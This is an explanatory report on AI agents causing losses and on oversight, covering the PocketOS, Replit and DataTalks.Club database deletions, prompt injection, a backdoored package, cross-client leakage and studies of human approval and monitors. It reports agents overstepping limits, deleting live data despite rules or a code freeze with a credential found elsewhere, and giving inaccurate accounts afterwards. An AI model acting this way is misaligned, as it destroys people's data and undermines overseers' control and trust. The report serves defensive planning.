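A 30-hour outage appears often in press reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The figure probably comes from Crane's complaint that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. He did not measure how long the software was down. When he wrote, customers were already working again, but without three months of records, which they got back about two days after the deletion.

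### Where the accounts differ

Railway published its version in Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a company blog post.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway's tokens all have full power, and nothing warned him | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the broadest access |
| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Agrees, and adds that its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
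| The backups | Deleted with the volume, as Railway's own documentation warns | Separate disaster backups existed offsite, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| The recovery | Three months of data missing on Saturday, restored on Sunday | All data recovered |

The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained after the recovery. This conflicts with what both Crane and Railway said afterwards. The claim probably describes the old backup that Crane used on Saturday.

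The dispute about the token is harder to settle. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and its environments, and says "the right scope existed", though he concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. But these scopes limit where a token works more than what it can do there, and Crane needed a token that could only change domains. If his domains belonged to the live service, a token for that service alone might still have been able to delete its database.

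Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but published no comment from either, and The Deep Dive reports that neither company had made a public statement. In documentation that Crane quotes, Cursor promises guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy production environments. Crane says his project had explicit safety rules, but he does not establish in his post whether Cursor's guardrails were switched on or why they failed.

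### What would have stopped it

Each step needed the one before it, so a single working safeguard at almost any point would have prevented the loss.

| Step | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The credential did not match | The harness halts after a failed login and asks a person |
| The agent found a token in another file | A sandbox lets the agent read only the files for its task |
| The token could delete storage | The token covers domain changes only |
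| A job in staging reached production | Staging and production use separate accounts |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Deletion waits 48 hours, or needs a confirmation the agent cannot give |
| The visible backups disappeared too | A recent copy is with another provider, under another login |
| Nobody knew whether recovery was possible | The company has rehearsed a restore and knows whom to call |

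None of these depends on the model obeying an instruction. PocketOS had instructions, including one against guessing. The agent later quoted another, which prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that stores versions of code. Read literally, that rule didn't cover databases. A harness rule blocking the delete command in Railway's own command-line program would also have failed, because the agent contacted the API directly.

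Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. The delay is a strong safeguard when somebody notices the deletion quickly, as Crane did within ten minutes, but a weaker one for data that nobody looks at every day. If an agent deletes a client's photo archive at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before staff return to work.

IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), an article from a security advisory firm, blames human design choices such as excessive access and fragile backups. A rough formula shows why these matter as much as the quality of the model. Suppose a team runs N tasks a year, an agent attempts a wrong and destructive action in a share d of them, a share b of those attempts can reach production, and a share u of the resulting deletions is impossible to undo. The expected number of permanent losses is

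N × d × b × u.

To take invented numbers, a team with 10,000 tasks a year, d = 1/2,000, b = 0.2 and u = 0.1 should expect one permanent loss in ten years. Using a model that makes half as many destructive mistakes would halve the losses. Halving the share of attempts that can reach production would have the same effect, and it is the only one of the two factors that the team controls directly.

The safeguards must also be independent of each other. If the token that reaches production can also delete the backups, u rises from 0.1 to 1, and the team permanently loses data every year instead of every ten years. At PocketOS, one token let the agent bypass the staging boundary, the protection on the live data and the backups stored with that data.

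### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent had a clearer order. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that also hosts its users' software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It could do this because the freeze was only an instruction and did not remove the agent's access to the database.

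Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases would also have protected PocketOS.

In early 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club while cleaning up duplicates in Alexey Grigorev's cloud account. Grigorev, who runs the community, said he was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a stored list. The agent loaded an older list that included the live platform, then told Terraform to delete everything on that list. This erased two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later.

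Grigorev saw what the agent proposed, and it sounded reasonable to him. The command looked like a way to remove duplicates to anyone who didn't check which resources were on the list. An approval step would have helped only if it had shown him the name of the live database.

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person wanted | No changes | Deletion of duplicates | A routine task in staging |
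| What the agent deleted | The live database | The live platform and its database | The live database |
| How the data came back | Replit's rollback function | A copy held by Amazon | Railway's backups |

All three owners recovered their data from a copy the host still had, though two hadn't known it existed. Other companies may not be able to recover theirs. These cases are also easier to find than most because each owner described the incident publicly.

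An agent's speed limits how much damage a person watching it can prevent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,800 files. This case is less well documented than the other three.

An agency's agent does ordinary work and mostly causes harm through access that somebody gave it. METR and Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI laboratories' own agents had broken into Hugging Face and several other organisations, but those agents were taking tests of hacking ability.

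### Why a confession explains little

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as an admission on the record, and many headlines presented it that way.

An agent's explanation of its error is new text, written after the event. The model works from the earlier conversation, including its rules, its commands and the bad result, and from an angry user's question that implies it did something wrong. It can use these to write a convincing account of a guilty employee's reasoning, whether or not that account matches the process that produced the command. Nothing in the loop stores the real cause for the model to look up. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* accordingly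 advised readers to treat the details with skepticism.

Parts of the confession can still be useful because the log can show whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. The claim that the agent "guessed" cannot be checked this way. An investigator who rewords the question, or asks a fresh copy of the model to explain the same log, may get a different motive each time.

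Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that a rollback could not restore his database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. After an incident, a team should therefore cut off the agent's access, save the log and contact the host before asking the agent anything.

### How often might this happen?

The session logs that Tang and colleagues studied contain 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. These logs are a better starting point for estimating how often such episodes happen than the number of press reports. For example, the AI Incident Database lists articles about PocketOS from several outlets, but they largely repeat one founder's post.

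As an illustration only, a team that ran 50,000 sessions a year at that rate would have

50,000 × 11 / 20,574 ≈ 27

such episodes a year. An agency with 2,000 sessions would have about one, and roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one. Because the estimate is based on 11 cases, chance alone makes anything from about 13 to 48 a year plausible for the larger team.

The severity ratings, which a model assigned, are probably a larger source of error. If one in a thousand of the 16,107 episodes rated as less serious was actually hard to reverse, the count would rise from 11 to 27, and the larger team's figure would rise from 27 to about 66 a year. If half of the 11 were rated too severely, the larger team's figure would fall to about 13 a year.

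Selection bias could make the estimate too low, because developers who publish their logs may be more experienced with agents than most, and these developers were present to interrupt. It could also make the estimate too high, because a private team may give its agents less access to live systems than a hobbyist does. Episodes that are hard to reverse aren't always disasters. One of the 11 involved downgraded software packages, and only five affected outside systems, equivalent to about 12 such episodes a year for the larger team.

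The episodes will be unevenly spread. After a session with a failure of any kind, 52% of the next sessions in the same repository also had one, compared with 34% after a session without a failure. An agency may go a year without a serious incident and then have several on the same badly set up project. The figure of 27 is reason enough for a busy team to prepare for such an episode, but it is too imprecise to use for setting an insurance premium.

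### When outsiders plant instructions

The losses above were all accidents, but an outsider can also cause a loss deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. This works because a model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

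AI agents at an agency read a lot of text from strangers. A research agent opens competitors' websites, a support agent reads tickets from the public, and a campaign agent may read a brief that the client's supplier wrote. A client can also pass on a harmful file without knowing it. Someone who plants instructions in this material doesn't need a password, because the agent already has one.

OWASP (2025), an open-source community of security specialists, listed the ten main risks in agentic applications with input from more than 100 contributors. Goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do, comes first, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The list also includes agents that reuse or leak access they have inherited. This fits what happened at PocketOS well, although nobody attacked it. The same limits on access protect against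 both accidents and attacks.

The evidence for these risks has become more concrete. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2025 review of agent security described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition documents known vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breaches. The main finding, that prompt injection is behind most of these failures, covers only those that somebody discovered and disclosed, so it doesn't show what share of agents outsiders have misled. OWASP's quarterly round-up of exploits for April to June 2026 doesn't show how often exploits happen either, because it covers only six selected cases.

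Filters that look for planted instructions help, but an attacker can try again. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63%.

An agency therefore has to assume that some planted text will get through, and limit what the agent can do next. Willison, the programmer who looked for Bun's new code in Claude Code, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk of a leak. The agent that reads rivals' websites for a hotel, for example, doesn't need the hotel's guest list. A second agent with no web access can work with that list.

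Preventing leaks in this way does not prevent other damage. An agent with no private data can still follow instructions in a web page to delete content or raise a bid, so those actions need their own limits.

### Malicious packages and leaked credentials

Software teams build on packages, which are code that other people publish for anyone to use. In March 2026, somebody placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that connects software to language models, and the altered version stayed in Python's public package store for three hours. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. Far fewer companies were probably affected, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

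Dozens of agent frameworks include LiteLLM, so a team could have installed it without knowing. Agents add to this risk because they can install a package during a task without anyone considering whether it is needed. Editor extensions and MCP servers need the same caution because they are also third-party code and often run with the user's access.

A team that pinned each package to a specific version and waited a week before accepting new ones would have avoided the bad version of LiteLLM. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the team can let a named person approve those early. The agent should not make that decision, because an attacker could plant an instruction that describes an update as urgent.

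The damage from a malicious package depends on which credentials it can reach. If a developer's laptop stores permanent tokens for 30 client websites, the agency has to replace all 30 after a compromise and check what each one was used for in the meantime. Agents can also leak a token by accident, for instance by copying it into code that the agency publishes or into a log that many people can read.

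Tokens that expire quickly make old leaks less useful. Railway's MCP server issues short-lived tokens through the browser, so no permanent token has to be stored in a file, and it lets the user choose which projects an agent may reach. The server offers only predefined tools, but an agent can still misuse one, so Abdelwahab's claim that this restriction means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The protection depends on what the tools can delete and whether someone can undo the deletion.

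### From one client to another

An agency can leak a client's information without an attacker or broken software. Suppose it works for two competing hotels. In the morning, an agent helps the first hotel plan a spring price of $120 and saves the figure in its notes. In the afternoon, an employee asks the same agent how the second hotel should price its rooms, and the agent uses the saved figure to recommend $115. The price looks sensible to the employee, who can't tell that it is based on the first hotel's confidential plan, and nobody at the second hotel asked for that information.

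Aikido, which sells security software, describes the underlying problem in *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* as agents reusing state and memory across sessions, roles and tenants (the separate customers of a shared system). An agent can carry one client's information into another client's job through its notes, a continuing conversation or a report it copies as a template. Few agencies have publicly described such a leak, but that is weak evidence that leaks are rare, because a reviewer who works for only one client has no way to recognise another client's prices.

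Access can spread in the same way, because one Railway account token covers every workspace its owner belongs to. If an agency gives each of ten clients a separate workspace but stores an account token on a laptop, any agent that finds the token can reach all ten workspaces. An instruction planted in one client's file could then lead the agent to another client's data.

Shared access also increases the damage each error can do. If an agency has 30 clients, and the work for each has a 1% chance a year of producing a serious error, separate access means that about 0.3 clients a year are affected on average. If one login covers all 30 clients and each error affects everything the login can reach, the average rises to 9 clients a year, even though the agent makes no more errors.

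To keep clients' data separate, an agency needs to start each job in a new session, with a separate store of notes and an access token that works only for that client. It can test this by putting a harmless invented fact in one client's files and asking the agent about it while the agent is working for another client. If the agent knows the fact, the separation has failed. If it doesn't, staff should also ask it to open the first client's files, because it may have access to them without having read them yet.

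## What oversight works, and when does human approval fail?

Oversight works best when software limits what an agent can access, and people review only the few actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. Human approval fails when requests come too often or give too little information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Once they had answered 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%.

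### Six safeguards and what they miss

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent repairing a hotel's contact form needs the form's code and the staging site, but not the password to the booking database. Without that password, it can't delete the bookings even if it badly misreads the task. It can still break the form, because the task requires that access. Harmless permissions can also combine to cause harm. An agent that may read the guest list, create files and share links can publish the list online without exceeding any of its permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this problem by testing approval screens, including one that shows reviewers the combined effect of a series of actions.

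Separating test systems from live ones means giving staging and production different accounts, credentials and data. PocketOS lost its database because a job in staging could reach production. Separation protects the live site only until release, though, and staging never behaves exactly like production. A booking form may work for the two employees who test it but sell the same room twice when hundreds of guests use it. In advertising, the nearest equivalent is often a paused campaign, where staff can inspect the settings but can't see how customers will respond.

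An approval gate stops an agent from proceeding until a person agrees. It can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated, such as a summer offer with last year's dates, because the person has information that the software lacks. Its value depends on that person's attention and on what the request shows them, and someone must be available to answer. In a scheduled Claude Code run, a prompt waits until someone opens the session and responds, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A question at 11 p.m. can therefore delay a job until morning.

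An independent check catches work that an agent wrongly reports as finished. For example, when an agent reports that a hotel's new prices are live, a separate program can compare the public page with the price list. The program finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so it might confirm the prices on a page whose booking button is broken. A model acting as judge can look for more kinds of fault, but the one that graded freelance projects was far too lenient.

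An audit log, kept outside the agent's control, records each action, its time and the authority for it. Like the PubMatic log that Rise uses, it helps staff reconstruct a mistake but does not prevent one. Adding alerts can shorten the time a mistake continues. If an agent starts overspending by $100 an hour at 8 p.m. on Friday, the client loses $6,000 by 8 a.m. on Monday, but only about $100 if an alert reaches someone within the hour. Frequent false alarms make alerts less effective.

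Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. A team doesn't know whether its rollback works until it has restored a copy and timed the restore. Rollback can't recall an email, recover money spent on advertising or make a leaked document secret again. It can also destroy good data. For example, restoring last night's database deletes the bookings made this morning.

### Which actions need a person?

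An agency can choose a rule for each action by asking whether it could undo the action at an acceptable cost and how much harm the action could do before it is undone.

| Reversibility and consequence | Coding | Campaigns | Research | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little harm | Read code, edit files on staging, run tests | Read reports, draft advertisements outside the account | Search the web, take notes | Free |
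| Easy to undo, some harm before anyone notices | Publish a text correction that staff can reverse in a minute | Change a bid slightly under a platform cap, block one poor-quality site | Update a price tracker that staff consult | Logged, with alerts |
| Hard to undo, or serious harm before anyone could | Publish payment code, change a live database's structure | Launch a campaign, raise a budget, publish a new claim about price | Send a client a report, email someone outside the agency | Approved |
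| Impossible to undo, with severe harm | Delete live data or backups, change the agent's own permissions | Raise the account's spending cap, upload a customer list to a new platform | Use one client's confidential data in another client's job | Forbidden |

An agent should not have the access it would need to perform a forbidden action. If the agency needs to delete an old database, an employee can do it by hand. Using one client's data for another client is wrong whether an agent or an employee does it.

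The same action can belong in different rows at different agencies. Editing a file is harmless on staging, but if the hosting service automatically publishes every saved change, each edit also goes live. An agency should sort its actions by tracing what happens after each one, and do this again when it connects a new tool.

Messages to people are easy to misclassify because sending one takes so little effort. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode in his own Claude Code not to approve emails or chat messages. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer who otherwise lets the agent work alone reads each of its comments on colleagues' code before it is posted. Engineers there also block the most dangerous commands outright, including those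 that delete a folder and everything in it. Vorwerck wrote these accounts for Anthropic's site, so they show how satisfied customers set limits but not how often the limits fail.

Few actions should need approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so an agency that runs campaigns should expect a higher share of irreversible ones.

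### Eight agents and one reviewer

If an agency puts too many actions behind approval, it soon runs out of human attention. Eight agents that each make 15 requests an hour produce 120 requests. At 30 seconds each, the time needed is

8 × 15 × 30 seconds = 3,600 seconds,

which is one person's whole hour. That person can do no other work and has no time to investigate anything odd. If all eight agents ask at the same moment, the last one waits three and a half minutes for the reviewer to begin. Understanding an unfamiliar command can easily take two minutes, and at that pace the same 120 requests would need four hours of review for every hour the agents work.

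The agency can instead calculate how many approval requests its staff have time to answer. An account manager who can spare 15 minutes an hour can answer 30 requests at 30 seconds each, or fewer than four from each of the eight agents. At two minutes each, the manager can answer only seven in total.

Sending managers fewer approval requests helps more than having them read faster. If only one request in twenty concerns an action that needs a person, a manager with an hour to review 120 requests would need to see only 6. Spending five minutes on each would take half the hour.

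*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes the same imbalance across whole organisations. A company can add agents in minutes by paying for more computing, but it can't add verification or human attention as quickly. This theory still needs testing, although the growing review queues in software teams fit it well.

### How people respond to requests

Many software practitioners admit that they don't read permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so respondents probably read requests less carefully than they reported. One interviewee said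 that checking everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People look more closely at requests that seem dangerous. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This only helps if the danger is visible in the request. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

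That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents harming files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some cases had both problems). According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line. For a campaign change, "Raise Hotel A's daily budget from $1,000 to $10,000, starting now" gives a reviewer much more information than a tool name and a string of numbers.

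Some approvals last much longer than the user intended. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they choose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. In the ordinary version tested, this choice gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. An alternative version limited each grant to a defined boundary, so users could still avoid repeated prompts, but a careless click gave the agent less access.

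Anthropic's usage data show how habits change with experience. In the data that it published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

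Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. The reasons for interruptions only partly support this. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks that need more correction. Users also cannot interrupt an agent that works while they sleep.

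By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if 2% of commands were dangerous and users caught every one, they would still approve 98%. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent would do, and it arrives when users are already deciding what they want. They may reject a plan over taste rather than safety, but they must have read at least some of it.

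An agency can ask the client's account manager to approve one plan instead of forty commands. The harness still has to enforce the plan's limits, because an agent can depart from the plan after approval.

### Tests with known bad actions

Anthropic's experiment measured attention more directly than approval rates do. Each tester worked on a coding task and answered ordinary permission prompts. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, and the testers did not know what behaviour the study was measuring. They refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases.

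Anthropic also gave the same commands to the separate model that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 (89%). People caught only 6 of the commands that the model missed, so adding hurried human review to the automated check would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them. Anthropic also gives no matching figure for harmless commands that auto mode blocked, and a filter can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

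In an independent experiment, reviewers were more attentive but showed a similar weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

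| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passed some actions and sent the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set standing rules in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

In the second group, the model correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for approval. The protection failed because the person approved 46% of them.

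Standing rules did worst because people avoided firm decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked every unrequested action they covered. An "ask" rule still depends on the same tired person, so agencies should settle as many decisions as they can in advance.

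Participants who had to approve or refuse each action spent about 8 seconds on each one. At that speed, one person could handle 120 requests in 16 minutes, but would let through many that they should refuse. These participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they read plain descriptions instead of commands and had only 18 decisions to make. The comparison between Yan's groups needs some caution because she recruited part of the standing-rules group later, and the difference between that group and the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

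### A person in every task, or fewer approvals?

WPP Media's view that no task should be fully autonomous has support outside advertising. Anthropic cites a 2025 paper in which Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy. A person can also respond to events that no rule mentions. If a hotel has a fire on Friday morning, any employee would hold back an advertisement for its "sizzling summer weekend", even if it is within budget and the client approved it last week. Many practitioners want to keep this control. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission.

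Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks oversight should depend on whether somebody can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but it also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions were not a random sample, and users may choose manual approval when the work is already risky.

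Willison, who doesn't sell agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He describes an attack that he doubts any such filter could stop. The agent follows a software package's instruction to download some files before running its tests, which is a normal step, but the download program steals the user's data. He recommends running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

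The evidence supports him on routine actions. A limit on access works as well on the five-hundredth request as on the first, whereas human reviewers and automated filters both let some mistakes through. The evidence does not support taking people out of the task altogether. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, normally uses auto mode but checks every tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, according to Vorwerck.

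The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, because an agency can keep a named person in charge of every task without asking that person to approve every action. In the process that WPP Media's Elizabeth Harden described, a person approves a whole campaign before it starts, so they make one decision instead of several hundred.

### Correcting an agent while it works

A second model can also watch an agent and correct it without interrupting anyone. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Meta, where they work. They first examined almost 43,000 runs from five weeks of developers' ordinary use and found misbehaviour in about 29%. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, kept failing to use a tool properly in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in a loop in 5%. Some runs had more than one fault.

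The newer model still needed correction. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7% for Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often.

Wink works as follows.

1. The agent works normally. Every few steps, a separate model reads the record of the run so far, without making the agent wait.
2. If the model detects misbehaviour, it writes a short correction, such as a reminder of the original task or the right way to call a tool.
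3. The harness adds the correction to the agent's context, where the developer doesn't see it.
4. The agent reads the correction before choosing its next action, and may or may not follow it.

Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. They used a model to judge whether each run recovered, meaning that the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress in the next 15 steps. The recovery rate was 90.9% in runs that needed one correction and 79.1% in those that needed several.

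These rates overstate what Wink achieved, because some agents would have recovered anyway. The researchers saw agents get back on course before a late correction arrived. Recovery also doesn't mean the finished work was right. A 15-day trial, in which half of the traffic ran with Wink and half without, gives a better measure. With Wink, developers intervened 4.2% less often per session, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens, and 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. In a separate comparison, 15.1% of checks found misbehaviour when Wink corrected the agent, compared with 18.6% when it only monitored the agent.

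Savings of 4% or 5% are valuable to a company with thousands of developers, but an agency with eight agents might not notice them. Wink also can't replace permissions. The agent ignored the correction in 37% of the failed recoveries that the team analysed. And because Wink reads the record after the agent has acted, it would detect a database deletion only after it had happened.

### Approvals that no longer apply

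A careful approval can still fail if the work changes afterwards. For example, a hotel manager might approve a landing page, and the agent might then shorten the cancellation terms to fit the layout before publishing it. The page would be recorded as approved, although the manager never saw the published version.

*Loop Engineering*, written by staff of the design company MewDesign, proposes tying each approval to one exact version of the work, one action and one environment. An approval would lapse if anyone changed the work, and an agent could use it only once. Permission to release on the test system would not count as permission to release to customers.

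The company's records contain one clear example of this rule working. After a change had passed its tests, a later review led to a new version, and the system discarded the earlier approval and test results. An hour later, a reviewing agent found that the automatic tests for the new version still referred to an older state of the code, and it stopped the release even though those tests had passed.

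Strict approval slows work down. In the same case, the system had rejected a reply to the original plan that added extra words to the required phrase, and a valid approval came two hours later. The change took almost nine hours to go from written plan to verified test release, including time spent waiting for people.

Agents in long runs can also repeat an action by mistake. For example, an agent might ask an advertising platform to create a campaign, lose the connection before the reply arrives, and try again. The client then has two campaigns and twice the spending, although a person approved only one. *Loop Engineering* has agents look for an existing result before they act, and label each action so that repeats are recognisable. It also has agents reserve a piece of work before changing it, but two agents can still collide if they check at the same time.

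MewDesign has its reviewing agent read the approved plan, the actual changes and the test results for itself, so that it doesn't repeat the builder's mistakes. For a release, the evidence must come from a different system from the one that carried it out, so the deployment tool's report must be checked against the running site.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of 50 records on 26 pieces of work, created over about two and a half days in July 2026. Five changes reached the point of a test release, of which three went ahead and two stopped. There was no comparison group, outsiders can't see the original records, and the system's main designer did the analysis. Nobody tested the protection against duplicates by deliberately interrupting an agent. *Loop Engineering* acknowledges these limits. Its case shows that the method can work in one company, but doesn't show that it prevents more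 losses than a simpler method.

### Official guidance

Public bodies recommend many of the same safeguards. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance and to choose checkpoints at which a person must approve significant actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked before.

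NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework covers AI systems in general and recommends that organisations define and document how people oversee a system, and have a way to switch it off if it misbehaves. Both frameworks are voluntary. An agency can set up every recommended checkpoint and still send one person 120 requests an hour, so it also needs to do the arithmetic above.

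### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

People usually give agents more freedom as they get used to them, but familiarity is a poor reason to do so if it also makes people less attentive. An agency can instead increase an agent's autonomy based on its measured results for each kind of task. The thresholds in this table are suggestions, which an agency should adjust according to how serious its own mistakes would be.

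| Stage | What the agent does | Widen when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Proposes changes that staff make themselves | Staff accept 95 of the last 100 proposals unchanged | The agent proposes something that would have caused serious harm |
| Acts after approval | Makes each change once a person agrees | 300 changes in a row cause no serious error, and reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted bad requests | Requests take more than 15 minutes of a reviewer's hour, or reviewers miss more than 2 of 20 |
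| Acts and reports | Makes small changes within enforced limits, and staff check one in ten | Another 300 changes cause no serious error, and staff have restored an earlier version in a timed test | The agent causes a serious error or tries to exceed a limit |
| Runs unattended | Works overnight within the same limits | Does not apply | An alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes, or a restore test fails |

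The figure of 300 comes from the same formula as the reliability of long runs. If errors are independent, an agent that makes a serious error on 1% of its actions has only a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without one. A record of 300 actions with no serious errors is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

An agency will never collect enough evidence about some actions to let an agent take them without approval. An agent that adjusts 30 bids a day makes 300 adjustments in ten days. If the agency launches ten campaigns a month, 300 launches take two and a half years, and the model will have changed several times by then. Rare actions with serious consequences should therefore still require human approval, however well the agent does at everything else.

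An agency can test whether approval still works by planting fake bad requests among the real ones. Once or twice a week, it sends the reviewer a harmless fake, such as a budget with an extra zero, and records whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic's experiment used the same method. If the reviewer misses several, the agency should send fewer requests or explain them better before blaming the reviewer.

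*Loop Engineering* suggests other things to track, which an agency could review each month: attempts to act without authority, duplicated effects, the number of human decisions and how long each takes, and whether an outsider can explain an important change from the records alone. Wang and Liu also suggest holding back new work when finished work is waiting for verification. For example, an agency could stop its agents from starting new jobs once the oldest unchecked job has waited a day.

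If the agency changes the agent's model, harness or connectors, it should move the agent back at least one stage, because the earlier record came from a different system. The person on duty needs to be able to cut off the agent's access immediately, without asking a manager or relying on the agent to cooperate. The agency should test this cutoff during a real run and check afterwards that scheduled jobs and sub-agents have also stopped.

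## Who answers to the client and the law when an agent errs?

A business answers to its customers for what an agent publishes in its name, even if its agency ran the agent. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have rejected the excuse that an AI system was responsible for its own statements. How much the business can recover from its agency depends mostly on their contract. The agency can usually recover very little from its software vendor.

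### A false offer and an overspent budget

Suppose an agency's agent runs a hotel's advertising and makes both mistakes described earlier over one weekend. It advertises "free cancellation" although only flexible rates include it, and it sets the daily budget at $10,000 instead of $1,000, which costs the hotel $25,000 instead of $2,500.

The extra $22,500 of advertising brought in bookings that earn the hotel $9,000, so the overspending cost it $13,500. The hotel also lets 30 guests on non-refundable rates cancel, at a cost of $200 each, which brings its total loss to $19,500. The hotel pays the agency $4,000 a month, and the agency pays $300 a month for the AI software.

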